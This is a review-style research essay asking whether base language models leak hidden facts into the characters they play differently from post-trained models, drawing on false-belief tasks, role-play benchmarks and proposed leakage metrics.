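# Do base language models leak knowledge into their characters differently from post-trained ones?

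## What knowledge leakage is, and how the two kinds of model play characters

Large language models are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, and they are commonly used to write lines for characters in games, companion apps and social simulations. A recurring fault in these characters is knowledge leakage, in which what a character says or does depends on a fact the character could not know. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a game character who does not understand Spanish but overhears two mechanics say, in Spanish, that there is a mirror in the warehouse. When a companion asks what they said, the character replies that they were talking about a mirror in the warehouse. The language model behind the character had the Spanish sentence in its input. When Zhang changed only the object and place in that sentence, the reply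 changed to match, so the character's answer was not a lucky guess.

Psychologists call it the "curse of knowledge" when people fail to set aside what they know while reasoning about someone who knows less. Most tests for this failure in language models use chat assistants, which have gone through two stages of training. There is much less published evidence about base models, which have gone through only the first stage, and it is unclear whether they leak knowledge less, more or differently.

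Knowledge leaks when a character's words or actions depend on a fact the character shouldn't know. Mentioning the fact is only one sign of this. A character who walks straight to the warehouse to look for the mirror has leaked knowledge, even if they never speak of the mirror. But saying "try the warehouse" isn't leakage if it's a pure guess.

A leaked fact can come from the prompt, the text a model receives before it replies, or from what the network learned in training. The first kind is in-context leakage, as in the Spanish case, and the second is stored-knowledge leakage. *TIMECHARA* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the second with a model that plays Harry Potter in his fifth year at school and mentions his marriage to Ginny Weasley, which is still years away. The question doesn't need to bring up the marriage, because the network has learned the whole series. Experimenters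 can control in-context leakage more easily, because they can rewrite one sentence of a prompt and see whether the reply changes to match. Changing what a network has learned from thousands of documents is much harder, so tests of stored knowledge have to rely on less direct scoring.

### Two ways of producing a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers build an assistant. In pretraining, they train a network to predict what comes next, given the opening of a document such as a book, news article, piece of code or forum thread. A network with only this training is a base model. It continues whatever text it receives, so if the text is a story, it continues the story, including what the characters say and do.

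Marks and his co-authors at the AI company Anthropic give an example from the base version of the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job. The narration includes the fact that David has been after the same job for months, which Linda does not know, and he ends up writing her a lukewarm reference. If the story continued and Linda spoke, the same network would produce her line, with David's ambition described a few sentences earlier in the text. Here, "host network" means the trained network that produces every voice, and "character" means any speaker or agent whose words or choices it produces.

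A base model can also hold up one side of a conversation, usually by continuing a transcript that stops where the next speaker should answer. Marks and colleagues describe an early assistant that worked this way, with fourteen sample conversations placed before the real one. A prompt that starts with several worked examples like these is called a few-shot prompt. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) builds on this arrangement to give a general description in which a next-word predictor inside a turn-taking system plays a character or, in a more careful version, maintains a range of possible characters at once.

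In the second stage, post-training, developers train the base model further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing helpful and accurate answers and discouraging wrong or harmful ones. The resulting post-trained model and its base model form a matched pair. According to Marks and colleagues, the Assistant in those dialogues is itself a character, which post-training refines and makes the default. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, likewise allow that a model able to simulate many characters may have a default one, especially after this sort of training.

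A post-trained model usually plays somebody else only when instructed to. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used the bare instruction "You are X" to have a model speak in the first person as a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. In a separate condition, they asked the same model to write stories about characters. In both cases, the instruction goes to a model that would otherwise answer as the Assistant. A base model continuing Linda's story has no such default speaker; at most, the text implies an author.

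Philosophers still debate which of these entities, if any, could have interests of its own, and the question gives leakage some moral weight. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, point out that deciding whether language models deserve welfare protections requires first identifying the entities that might be moral patients, meaning beings whose good counts for its own sake. The candidates they survey include the model in general, the hardware that runs it, the model as it runs in a single conversation, and the persona. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours a virtual entity that belongs to one thread of conversation. Keeling and Street argue that characters may have beliefs and desires distinct from those of the networks that simulate them, though they stay neutral on whether characters are conscious. Marks and colleagues recommend treating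 the Assistant persona, rather than the underlying network, as if it had moral status, whether or not it does. The philosopher Simon, according to the summary in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), holds that if a network of this type were conscious, its experience would lie at the level of its own computation and would not automatically be the character's. If the host network did have its own viewpoint, as a host-level knower behind the characters, it and the characters would be separate candidates for welfare protections, and treating the Assistant well might do nothing for the network. Such a viewpoint might show in a leak, although ordinary text prediction can also produce leaks.

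### Measuring a leak

Counting how often a character mentions the hidden fact overstates leakage, because some mentions are guesses. Zhang corrects for this by writing every scene twice. In one pair, an invented volunteer, Mira Sen, is present while Alex says the glove is in the church, but the scene record marks the remark as inaudible to her. The twin scene is identical except that Alex says the broom is in the stairwell. In both scenes, somebody then asks Mira what she has learned about the item and where it is. One small post-trained model had her answer in the first scene that she heard Alex mention the glove in the church, "though he wasn't speaking to me directly", and in the twin scene had her report the broom in the stairwell.

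Net use, written D, compares the two facts:

D = P(reply uses the hidden fact) − P(reply uses the matched absent fact)

The matched absent fact comes from the twin scene and appears nowhere in the current one. Suppose that 60 of a model's 100 replies use the hidden fact and 5 use the absent one. Net use is then 60 − 5 = 55 percentage points. The subtraction removes guessing because a guess does not depend on which twin the model is given. If a model ignored Alex's remark and had Mira suggest the church every time, the reply would score +1 in the glove scene, where the church is the hidden place, and −1 in the broom scene, where it is the absent one, for an average of zero.

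Net use is an average over many replies, so it measures the size of the leak but doesn't identify which replies leaked. It also depends on what counts as use. Zhang counts a reply as use if it names either the object or the place. Requiring both gives lower numbers, so net use is comparable only between results scored the same way.

Net use can also be low because a character says very little or wanders off the subject. To check for this, the experimenter measures permitted use, which is the share of replies that use the same fact when the character is allowed to know it. In Mira's scene, the experimenter does this by switching the audibility mark from false to true.

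This precaution is especially important when one of the models is a base model, which may not answer the question at all. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a base model's characters bring up the fact in only 15% of replies when they are free to (permitted use), and that its net use is 10 points. For its post-trained partner, the figures are 95% and 55 points. On net use alone, the base model appears to leak less than a fifth as much. But its net use is two thirds of its permitted use, compared with about 58% for the post-trained model. Taking permitted use into account can therefore reverse a ranking.

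When a leak occurs, the model may have failed to register that the character could not hear, or it may have registered this and produced the fact anyway. To tell these cases apart, researchers ask a boundary question, which is a separate, out-of-character query about what the character can perceive or know. For Mira, the question was whether she heard the utterance, and the only allowed answers were yes and no. The model that had her talk about the glove correctly answered no.

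*CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built on this distinction for stored knowledge. Models played 40 real and fictional characters and were asked about things outside each character's time or world. One question asked whether the character recognised the thing. Another, in a separate run, asked for a concrete fact about it, with four possible answers and the option of declining. GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, correctly denied recognition 91.3% of the time but declined the factual question only 18.9% of the time. In 72.1% of cases it correctly denied recognition but still answered the factual question, while in 8.9% it failed on both questions. The first kind of failure was more common in all six models, though by a smaller margin in some (24.7% against 15.8% for Qwen3-8B).

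All six models were post-trained, so the result doesn't show what a base model would do. The recognition score is also flawed. The models answered in role and the right answer was always "No", so a model with a general lean towards "No" would look more aware than it was. Scenes where the right answer is "Yes", such as the one where Mira can hear Alex, test for this lean. A comparison of the two kinds of model must separate leaks caused by misreading the scene from other leaks. If a base model leaks because it ignores a line marking speech as inaudible, the leak is poor evidence about who or what holds the knowledge.

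### The format problem

Even with good measures, the two kinds of model are hard to compare because researchers normally prompt them differently. They give a base model the scene as text to continue (document format). They give a post-trained model the scene as an instruction (chat format) inside a chat template, the fixed set of markers that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. If the characters then leak knowledge at different rates, the cause may be the training, the prompt, or both.

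Giving each kind of model the other's format does not simply solve this. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), a small base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, produced gibberish when the prompt contained the template's markers. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without any chat formatting. The model treated the request as a fragment of a data file and wrote the rest of the file.

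*Steering grids* also contains an example of this confusion, though it doesn't concern leakage. When asked introspective questions, the post-trained version of Qwen3-1.7B used the word "philosophy" in 34% of replies, and the base version in fewer than 9%. But the base model was given plain text and the post-trained one its template, so the comparison mixes the effect of training with the handling of the template, as the paper acknowledges. It suggests a few-shot prompt for the base model as a cleaner test, but that test had not been run.

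Other researchers have tried to separate the effect of training from the effect of prompt format. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) holds the prompt constant by giving both kinds of model identical passages to complete. Because this may handicap models trained to answer questions, the paper also retests 21 post-trained models, using each model's own chat template and replacing the unfinished sentence with a question. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) studies matched pairs of base and post-trained models that choose a move after reading a dialogue. It runs each model with and without the template. The main comparison is between the two models in their usual formats, and the other two combinations, a base model with the template and a post-trained model without it, serve as controls. If adding the template moves the base model's behaviour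 towards its partner's, format accounts for at least part of the gap. *As a Language Model* (2026) also tests both kinds of model with and without the template, to learn how much the way a model refers to itself depends on its weights and how much on the template.

None of these studies measures leakage, but the worry applies to it too, because Zhang found that changing only the layout of the scene record raised one post-trained model's net use from 0 to about 60 points. The worked examples in a few-shot prompt add another complication, since they have to show characters answering questions, and those characters will either use only what they could know or leak. A base model continues the pattern in its prompt, so the examples may determine how much its characters leak in the test scene.

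## What theory predicts for each kind of model

### The simulator account

One common account of base models starts from their training in next-word prediction. Shanahan and colleagues call the network, together with the routine that draws one word at a time from its predictions, a simulator, and they call the characters in the resulting text simulacra. In their view, the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own, but a simulacrum can appear to have them for as long as the text portrays somebody who does.

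This account seems to predict that base models limit each speaker to what that speaker knows. People in novels, screenplays and interviews mostly talk from what they know, and someone who was out of the room asks what happened. A model that predicts such text well has to keep track of who knows what. It should therefore write lines that fit a speaker's ignorance of a fact, even when that fact appears a few sentences earlier.

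Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, used an imaginary encyclopedia to show how a network could learn this from text alone. A third of the encyclopedia's authors believe the propositions on list A, a third believe those on a different list B, and a third believe everything on both lists, contradictions included. Each article has one author, who writes only what they believe. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network to predict them without author labels.

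When the network then wrote articles, 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author, and 36% fitted only an author who believed both lists. A simple classifier reading the network's internal state at the fifth word identified the kind of author 98% of the time. Andreas also set the network's starting state to the average for A articles, and it then produced A propositions 89% of the time. The remaining samples fitted the author who believed both lists. They are small-scale examples of leakage, because material from list B appeared in text that should have come from an A author.

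Even a perfect predictor would make some of these mistakes. Suppose that the two lists are equally long and share nothing, and that authors pick from them at random. After one proposition from list A, there is a 1 in 3 chance that the author believes both lists. Each further A proposition halves the odds, so after five the chance is 1 in 33. The predictor's uncertainty about the author shrinks as the text goes on, but an article's opening lines provide little evidence.

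Shanahan and colleagues make a related point using twenty questions. A person playing the game picks an object and sticks to it. A language model only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, so if the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object each time. The same should hold for Mira Sen, the volunteer who could not hear Alex's remark about the glove. Unless the text settles the matter, a base model may write Mira as having missed the remark in one run and caught it in the next. On this account, a leak rate describes how the model distributes probability over possible versions of Mira.

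### Two sources of leakage in one formula

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, turn this idea into a formula, building on Andreas:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here u is the next utterance, c is the dialogue so far, and z is the speaker's state, including beliefs, emotions and goals. The term p(z | c) is the probability of each possible state given the dialogue, and p(u | c, z) is the probability that a speaker in that state would say u. The integral sums the product of the two over all possible states.

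The formula describes how people produce text. Kang and colleagues argue that a base model approximately follows it, because pretraining penalises any gap between the model's probabilities and those of the training text. With unlimited representative data and perfect training, there would be no gap.

For leakage, it is enough to consider two speakers, one who knows the hidden fact and one who doesn't. Write w for the weight the model puts on the knowing speaker, k for how often that speaker states the fact, and e for how often the ignorant speaker does. Then:

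leakage = w × k + (1 − w) × e

Suppose, with invented figures, that the knowing speaker states the fact 80% of the time and the ignorant one 2% of the time, by guessing. Leakage then depends heavily on the weight:

| Weight on the knowing speaker | Share from the knowing speaker | Share from the ignorant speaker | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0% | 1.9% | 5.9% |
| 30% | 24.0% | 1.4% | 25.4% |
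| 60% | 48.0% | 0.8% | 48.8% |

If the ignorant speaker names the matched absent fact as often as the hidden one, and the knowing speaker never names it, net use in the middle row is 25.4 − 1.4 = 24 points.

All the leakage in the table beyond guessing comes from doubt about who is speaking. But a model can also leak because it imitates ignorance badly, even when it is nearly sure the speaker is ignorant. If it puts only 5% of the weight on the knowing speaker, but its supposedly ignorant speaker states the fact 22.5% of the time, leakage is again 25.4%, so we can't tell from the overall rate which fault a model has. More evidence about the speaker could help distinguish them. If the scene makes it certain that Mira heard nothing, the weight on the knowing speaker falls to zero. Leakage then drops to 2% in a model that was only in doubt about the speaker, but only to 22.5% in one that imitates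 ignorance badly.

Doubt about the speaker is probably common because character descriptions are short. Kang and colleagues note that a few demographic traits fit a huge number of people, so two runs from the same description may produce people who contradict each other. They don't count this as a model error. In the case of stored-knowledge leakage, the description "a shopkeeper in her fifties" leaves open whether she has read the Harry Potter books. A long life story, which Kang and colleagues recommend for getting a base model to portray one specific person, would reduce this doubt.

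Some evidence suggests that the implied speaker affects which facts a model states. Andreas describes an experiment by Lin, Hilton and Evans with questions whose most frequent answer on the internet is wrong. With a standard prompt, about 38% of answers were truthful. The share rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave any information about the test questions. The experiment shows that a network can hold an answer and produce it or not depending on who seems to be talking. However, it doesn't compare base and post-trained models, and the speakers differ in honesty and care as well as in knowledge.

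### Why base models might leak anyway

Fiction complicates the prediction because the novelist who writes Mira's line knows where the glove is. Zhang suggests that this is the source of the curse of knowledge in language models. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and mention what the characters failed to notice, so models have been trained extensively to continue a scene with full knowledge of it. If this knowing-author explanation is right, leakage should already be present before post-training.

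This explanation is incomplete, because a novelist who knows everything can still write a convincingly ignorant character. Leaks would have to come either from slips in the training text or from a network that has learned to inform the reader better than it has learned to keep characters ignorant. In an example from Andreas, a model does both in adjacent sentences. Pat watches somebody drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, the model had Pat predict that they would fall at the same rate. When the prompt said that Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the ball would land first, then explained in the next sentence that this was incorrect. If the explanation had been part of Pat's prediction, it would have been a leak. The sample came from text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model with some training in following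 instructions, so the example illustrates the idea but doesn't test a base model.

Other kinds of document, such as forum threads, may encourage leakage more directly, because anyone who replies can usually read everything above. A network trained on many such threads may well learn to treat earlier text as something every speaker has seen. Scene records that mark a remark as inaudible are much rarer.

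Evidence from pretraining is consistent with early leakage. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tests models throughout pretraining on the false belief task, in which one character puts an object somewhere, another moves it, and the model completes a sentence about where the first character thinks it is or will look for it. Models of every family and size tested did best when the character had the same information as the observer. A tendency to report what is true in the story instead of what the character believes would produce this pattern, because the model would be wrong only when the character missed the move. But choosing between two locations is much simpler than speaking freely in a role, and the result includes no comparison with post-trained models.

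Base models might also leak more stored knowledge because they can recall more of it. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) compares a base model that completes text with an instruction-tuned model from the same family that answers in chat. The base model scored 0.116 higher overall and did better on every type of fact. The models differed in both training and prompt format, so both may contribute to the gap. In the two-speaker formula, better recall raises k, the rate at which the knowing speaker states the fact. This increases leakage only slightly when the knowing speaker has little weight. At a weight of 30%, raising k by ten percentage points adds three points of leakage.

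### How post-training could change the weight

According to Kang and colleagues, post-training is meant to produce predictable answers in one consistent voice. In their formula, the personality part of z then hardly depends on the dialogue, and p(z | c) mainly captures other things, such as the speaker's goals. If so, the prompt has much less influence on which speaker the model adopts, and leakage depends on how the remaining voice handles facts the character shouldn't know. A well-informed assistant that answers any question would raise the weight on the knowing speaker, perhaps from 30% to 60%, while one that carefully respects the limits of a role would lower it, perhaps to 5%.

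The main argument that post-trained models leak more is that their training rewards correct answers. When a companion asks Mira what Alex said, the correct answer is in the prompt. According to this answer-seeking explanation, the model still tends to give that answer even when instructed to be Mira.

School tests show how strong the tendency can be in post-trained models. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) tested six such models by telling them to answer as ten- and eleven-year-olds would. The models averaged between 96% and 99% correct, against 69% for real pupils and 38% for random guessing. The comparison included no base model, so the result cannot show whether reward is the cause. Kang and colleagues believe that both kinds of model struggle to "unknow" things. They add that base models reproduce many typical human errors, though usually less often than people make them.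 They offer this as an observation about open problems and give no figures for it.

A narrower range of voices could also increase leakage, even without a pull towards correct answers, because the lost voices may include those of people who don't know things. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds that, outside role-play, instruction-tuned models can state what a spread of outcomes should look like and still fail to produce outcomes with that spread. It also finds that the ability to describe the spread is already there before instruction tuning. A character model shows the same gap between description and production when it correctly says Mira heard nothing and then has her repeat the remark. But narrowing will reduce leakage if the remaining voice keeps strictly to what Mira can hear.

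The main reason to expect less leakage from post-trained models is that post-training teaches them to follow instructions in the prompt. A base model treats the line "Mira did not hear this" as more text that makes some continuations likelier than others, while a post-trained model can treat it as a rule. The weakness of this explanation is that a companion's question, such as "What did Alex say?", is also a request, and it invites the answer that the rule forbids. Whether the model follows the rule or the request may depend on training details that developers don't publish.

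Post-training may also improve reasoning about other people's perspectives, especially when it teaches a model to work through a problem before answering. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* found that model size predicted accuracy on the false belief task and instruction tuning did not, which gives little support to a general improvement. This result doesn't show whether longer reasoning helps with harder cases, or whether a model applies in role-play what it can work out in a test.

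### Predictions that would separate the explanations

If leakage comes from a model's uncertainty about the speaker, evidence that the speaker lacks the knowledge should reduce it. An experimenter could add earlier lines in which Mira asks what everybody is talking about, or strains to hear and gives up. A base model's net use should fall with each addition and eventually approach zero. The same lines should make less difference in a post-trained model whose voice hardly depends on context, unless the model treats them as instructions. If a base model's leakage levels off well above zero, the model is bad at imitating ignorance, regardless of what it infers about the speaker.

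The knowing-author explanation predicts that base models will leak substantially, and that they will leak more in narration, which steadily gives the reader information, than in a transcript of people who each know only their own part. It also predicts that a model will leak about the same amount whether it writes Mira's line as the scene's author or plays Mira. Zhang found roughly this in post-trained models, but that result does not show whether pretraining or post-training produced the leakage.

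If answer-seeking explains the difference between base and post-trained models, the gap should grow when somebody asks for the hidden fact and shrink when the character only has to decide what to do. Zhang's 11 open-weight post-trained models show part of this pattern. Their net use averaged 81.7 points when a companion asked what had been said and 50.1 when the companion asked what to do next. But any speaker mentions a fact more often when asked for it, so the drop is weak evidence without base-model results on the same questions. A third result fits the explanation less well. When the companion asked only whether the character had caught the remark, net use was still 52.7 points, even though "no" would have been a correct and complete answer.

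A sharper test of answer-seeking could use a scene which states that Alex is mistaken and the glove is somewhere else. If reward for correct answers causes the leak, a post-trained model should have Mira repeat the mistaken remark less often than a true one. The knowing-author explanation gives no particular reason to expect a difference, since authors report false rumours as readily as true ones.

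If instruction-following protects characters from leaked knowledge, the protection should depend on how explicitly the prompt states what they don't know. A post-trained model should leak much less than its base model when the prompt says what Mira cannot hear, but lose most of that advantage when the model has to infer this from her standing at the far end of a noisy hall. Zhang's results are compatible with this. Adding a sentence saying that the character did not speak the language lowered net use by an average of 32.7 points, although six of the 11 models still leaked at 39 to 69 points. A base model might show a similar drop, because the sentence is good evidence about the speaker as well as an instruction. The results would therefore support the instruction-following explanation only if the drop were larger in the post-trained model than in its base model.

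Better reasoning about perspectives should reduce leakage even when the boundary is only implied, and correct answers to the boundary question should become more common as leakage falls. Extra time to reason should also reduce leakage. In Zhang's tests, letting seven post-trained models think first raised net use for foreign speech by only 0.8 points. It lowered net use for unheard speech by 8.5 points, almost entirely because of one model. These models mostly knew the boundary already, so a lack of reasoning was probably not their main problem.

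Researchers could also test whether the change between the two kinds of model is gradual. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* creates intermediate models by adding a fraction of the weight difference between a tuned model and its base to the base model. It prompts them all in the base model's format, so only the weights differ. If net use in Mira's scene rose or fell steadily as the fraction increased, and permitted use did not drop, that would be stronger evidence that post-training caused the change than a comparison of the base and tuned models alone.

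An average over many scenes could hide these effects, because post-training may increase leakage in some scenes and reduce it in others. Suppose again, with the invented figures, that a base model leaks 25.4% of the time whether the scene states the boundary or only implies it. Its post-trained version leaks 5.9% of the time when the boundary is stated and 48.8% when it is implied. In a test with equal numbers of both scenes, the post-trained model would leak about 27% of the time, almost the same as the base model.

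## Experiments that test a base model beside its post-trained version

Five papers from 2026 each test base and post-trained models on the same task. Three use the false belief task, a fourth uses short puzzles built on the same idea, and the fifth compares how well models imitate human users in conversation. These abilities are related to leakage, but no task has a character speak freely in a scene with a hidden fact, so none of the papers measures how often either kind of model leaks.

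### The false belief task as a stand-in

In the early 1980s, the psychologists Wimmer and Perner told children about Maxi, who leaves some chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. His mother then moves the chocolate to a green cupboard. The children had to say where Maxi would look for it when he came home. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) recounts that none of the three- and four-year-olds correctly chose the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. A child who chooses the green cupboard is answering from their own knowledge instead of Maxi's. Language models can make the same mistake, a tendency called the reality default.

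Most of the evidence comes from 192 passages that Trott, Jones and colleagues wrote for a 2023 study, *Do Large Language Models Know What Humans Know?* In one, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. Marta moves the wine to the fridge while he is gone. David returns and wants to put the wine out, and the passage ends with an unfinished sentence, either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". In a matching version, David watches Marta move the wine before he leaves.

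There are 12 stories like this, each in 16 versions that vary whether the character sees the move, how the last sentence begins, and which location comes first and last in the text. Every passage mentions both locations twice, so a model can't succeed by picking the more frequent one. A bias toward repeating the most recent location cancels out over the full set.

The experimenter doesn't ask the model to write anything. Instead, they read off the probability the model gives to each location as the next word:

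log odds = log P(garage) − log P(fridge)

A positive value means that the model assigns the garage a higher probability, which is correct if David missed the move and wrong if he saw it.

The "goes to get" ending comes close to testing leakage in a character's actions. If David was out when Marta moved the wine and the model still sends him to the fridge, his choice depends on a fact he couldn't know. The version in which he watched her roughly matches permitted use, since he can then go to the fridge. The "thinks" ending is more like a boundary question because it refers directly to what David believes.

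But David never speaks in these passages. The model completes a narrator's sentence about him, and the score considers only two possible words, even if the model gives a third a higher probability. In the false belief task, the right answer is David's mistaken belief, so training a model to answer correctly should improve its score. In role-play, however, the same training could make David tell a companion that the wine is in the fridge, if the answer-seeking explanation is right. Post-training could therefore both raise false belief scores and increase leakage in role-play.

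### The same passages for both kinds of model

The 2023 study tested only text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI no longer supports, so it couldn't show what post-training does. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* repeats the experiment with 41 open-weight models, of which 21 are instruction-tuned and 20 are base models. The base models include the Pythia family, which has no tuned counterparts in the sample. Every model received the same unfinished passages as plain text.

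In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds shifted reliably with what the character had seen, always in the right direction. Average accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best models reached 74.5%, while the 613 people who took the test averaged 82.7%. The base version of OLMo 2 13B was among the top scorers, along with its instruction-tuned variants. In this family, at least, post-training made little difference to overall accuracy.

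Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, while instruction tuning and the amount of training text had no reliable effect. This doesn't rule out an effect of tuning. The 21 tuned models averaged 59.4% on the plain passages, and the overall average of 56.4% implies that the 20 base models averaged about 53%. Some of that gap of roughly six points probably comes from the Pythia models, which saw far less text than most newer models.

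When the researchers retested the tuned models with questions in chat format, average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%. The best models didn't improve, and the highest score still came from plain completion. Format therefore had a small effect on this task, at least for tuned models. The researchers didn't try the question version on the base models, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have helped base models too.

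A supplementary test of seven larger models also gives no clear ranking of base and tuned models. It included base and tuned versions of Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, plus a tuned Qwen 2.5 72B. All seven were sensitive to what the character had seen. The tuned Mixtral model had the lowest accuracy, 57.8%, and the tuned Llama 3 70B had the highest, 73.4%. The base models fell between them.

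Kouwenhoven and colleagues used the same 192 passages and did find a benefit from post-training. They tested 17 models from six families, including base models, instruction-tuned models and models with further training in reasoning. Both tuned groups did better than the base models. For the instruction-tuned group, the estimated advantage was 0.33 in the log odds of a correct answer, with a 95% credible interval from 0.07 to 0.57. That would raise a model from 50% correct to about 58%.

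Both sets of results are compatible with a modest advantage for tuned models, so the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* reduces each model to a single average, which leaves 41 data points for three predictors. Kouwenhoven and colleagues analyse every answer separately and give each model family its own baseline, so their estimate depends more on comparisons between related models. This makes a small effect easier to detect, but it may also make the effect look more certain than it is, because their analysis does not account for the 192 passages retelling only 12 stories.

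Kouwenhoven and colleagues had reason to expect this advantage. An earlier paper had suggested that post-training, which rewards a model for working out what a user wants, resembles the pressure on people to take each other's perspective in conversation. The result fits that idea, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that post-training just makes models better at giving the expected answers on tests.

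### The effect of the word "thinks"

Accuracy on these passages depends heavily on how the last sentence begins. When it says that David "thinks" the wine is somewhere, models lean towards the garage, whether or not he saw Marta move it. When it says that he "goes to get" the wine, they lean towards the fridge. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* found the same lean in people, with a strength near the middle of the range for models.

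The likely reason is how people ordinarily use the word "thinks". A speaker who knows that Bo went to the store will normally say that Alex "knows" it, because "thinks" hints that Alex may be wrong. A network trained on a lot of text could learn to connect "thinks" with mistaken beliefs. It would then get many false belief passages right without working out what David saw, but would make more errors in the passages where he watched the move.

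Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that larger models did better when the character had missed the move and worse when the character had seen it, so a model's score on the false belief passages alone is a poor guide to leakage. Instruction tuning partly reduced the effect of the word "thinks", while further training in reasoning made it stronger. A comparison that groups all post-trained models together could therefore miss both changes.

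### When sensitivity appears in training

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* tests copies of models saved at different stages of training. It covers three OLMo 2 models, with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and four Pythia models with up to 12 billion. The OLMo 2 models were trained on between 3.9 and 5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in the main stage of pretraining. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion.

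The Pythia models stayed around chance at every size, and so did the smallest OLMo 2 model, though it was trained on much more text. Only the 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models improved, and only towards the end of the main pretraining stage. A base model therefore seems to need both size and a lot of training text before it tracks what a character has seen. An experiment on a small or lightly trained base model could find heavy leakage for that reason alone.

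To get closer to a leak rate, the table converts the paper's accuracy figures into the share of passages in which a model preferred the object's current location, such as the fridge. A model that kept strictly to the character's knowledge would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second.

| Model and last sentence | Character missed the move | Character saw the move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
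| OLMo 2 13B, "goes to get" | 70.5% | 78.1% | 7.6 points |
| OLMo 2 13B, "thinks" | 32.5% | 50.3% | 17.8 points |
| Pythia 12B, "goes to get" | 71.2% | 68.1% | −3.1 points |
| Pythia 12B, "thinks" | 60.1% | 60.2% | 0.1 points |

Pythia 12B shows the reality default in a simple form, picking the current location most of the time with almost no regard to what the character saw. OLMo 2 13B's answers do depend on what the character saw, but with the "goes to get" ending it still sends most characters to a place they have no reason to look. These figures average over all of pretraining, including early copies that had learned very little, so they understate the finished base model's performance. By the end of pretraining, OLMo 2 13B was slightly above chance on the "goes to get" ending for characters who had missed the move.

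The researchers then tested OLMo 2 13B after each step of post-training, which began with example answers and then moved to preferences between answers. Accuracy hardly changed with "thinks", but with "goes to get" it improved markedly in the passages where the character had missed the move. This condition is the closest to a leaked action, and the comparison is unusually clean because it tests one base model and its own post-trained versions on the same passages. This result is the best evidence in these papers that post-training can reduce something like leakage.

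Still, this result covers one model and 48 passages from 12 stories, and the paper plots the improvement without stating its size. A model could also improve in this condition just by favouring the first location more. It would then have David go to the garage more often even when he had watched Marta move the wine, so permitted use would fall along with leakage. This is a real possibility because the paper describes Kouwenhoven and colleagues' results for OLMo 2 as small gains in the false belief passages and mixed changes in the others.

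A further test asked about Marta, who always knows where the wine is because she moved it. At the end of the main pretraining stage, OLMo 2 13B wrongly favoured the garage when the last sentence said what Marta "thinks". It also leaned more towards the garage when David had missed the move, although that doesn't affect what Marta knows. Marta seems to lose knowledge because David lacks it, whereas in leakage a character gains knowledge that someone else has.

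The model was also uneven on the basic facts. It learned to report an object's first and last locations before it learned to handle false beliefs, and it could usually name the person who had moved the object. But when asked who had first put the object in its place, it tended to name the wrong character. Some leaks in base models may therefore come from confusing the characters with one another, and such leaks would be poor evidence of a well-informed viewpoint behind the characters. The paper reports these extra tests for base models only.

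### Beliefs about beliefs

The largest gap between base and post-trained models comes from a harder task, in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026). The paper mainly studies the internal mechanism that keeps a character's belief separate from the truth, but it also measures behaviour.

In the simplest puzzle, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna do it. The model has to complete a sentence about what colour Carol thinks the cup is. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed, either by guessing unreliably or by favouring the most recent colour. Three with about 7 billion succeeded whichever painter came first.

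The researchers also swapped the painter whom Carol saw. The base model Qwen2.5-7B changed its completion to match in 99% of cases, and Mistral-7B did so in 99.5%. The swap resembles Zhang's method of rewriting a single detail of a scene. Base models look much better on this test than on the stories about David and Marta, which may be partly because the puzzle is only a few short sentences long and states explicitly what Carol did and didn't see.

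A second puzzle states both a belief and the truth, for example that Anna believes the cup is blue but it is really red. The model then completes a sentence about what Anna thinks, about what is really true, or simply about the cup. Without examples, the base models tended to repeat whichever colour came last. With four worked examples, their accuracy rose to between 95% and 100%, according to the paper's summary, although one table lists a belief score of 82% for Qwen2.5-7B. The instruction-tuned version scored 93% in the same table. The researchers warn that results for this pair varied between samples of items, so the 11-point gap is weak evidence. Across the models tested, the true colour replaced the believed one in at most 3% of cases.

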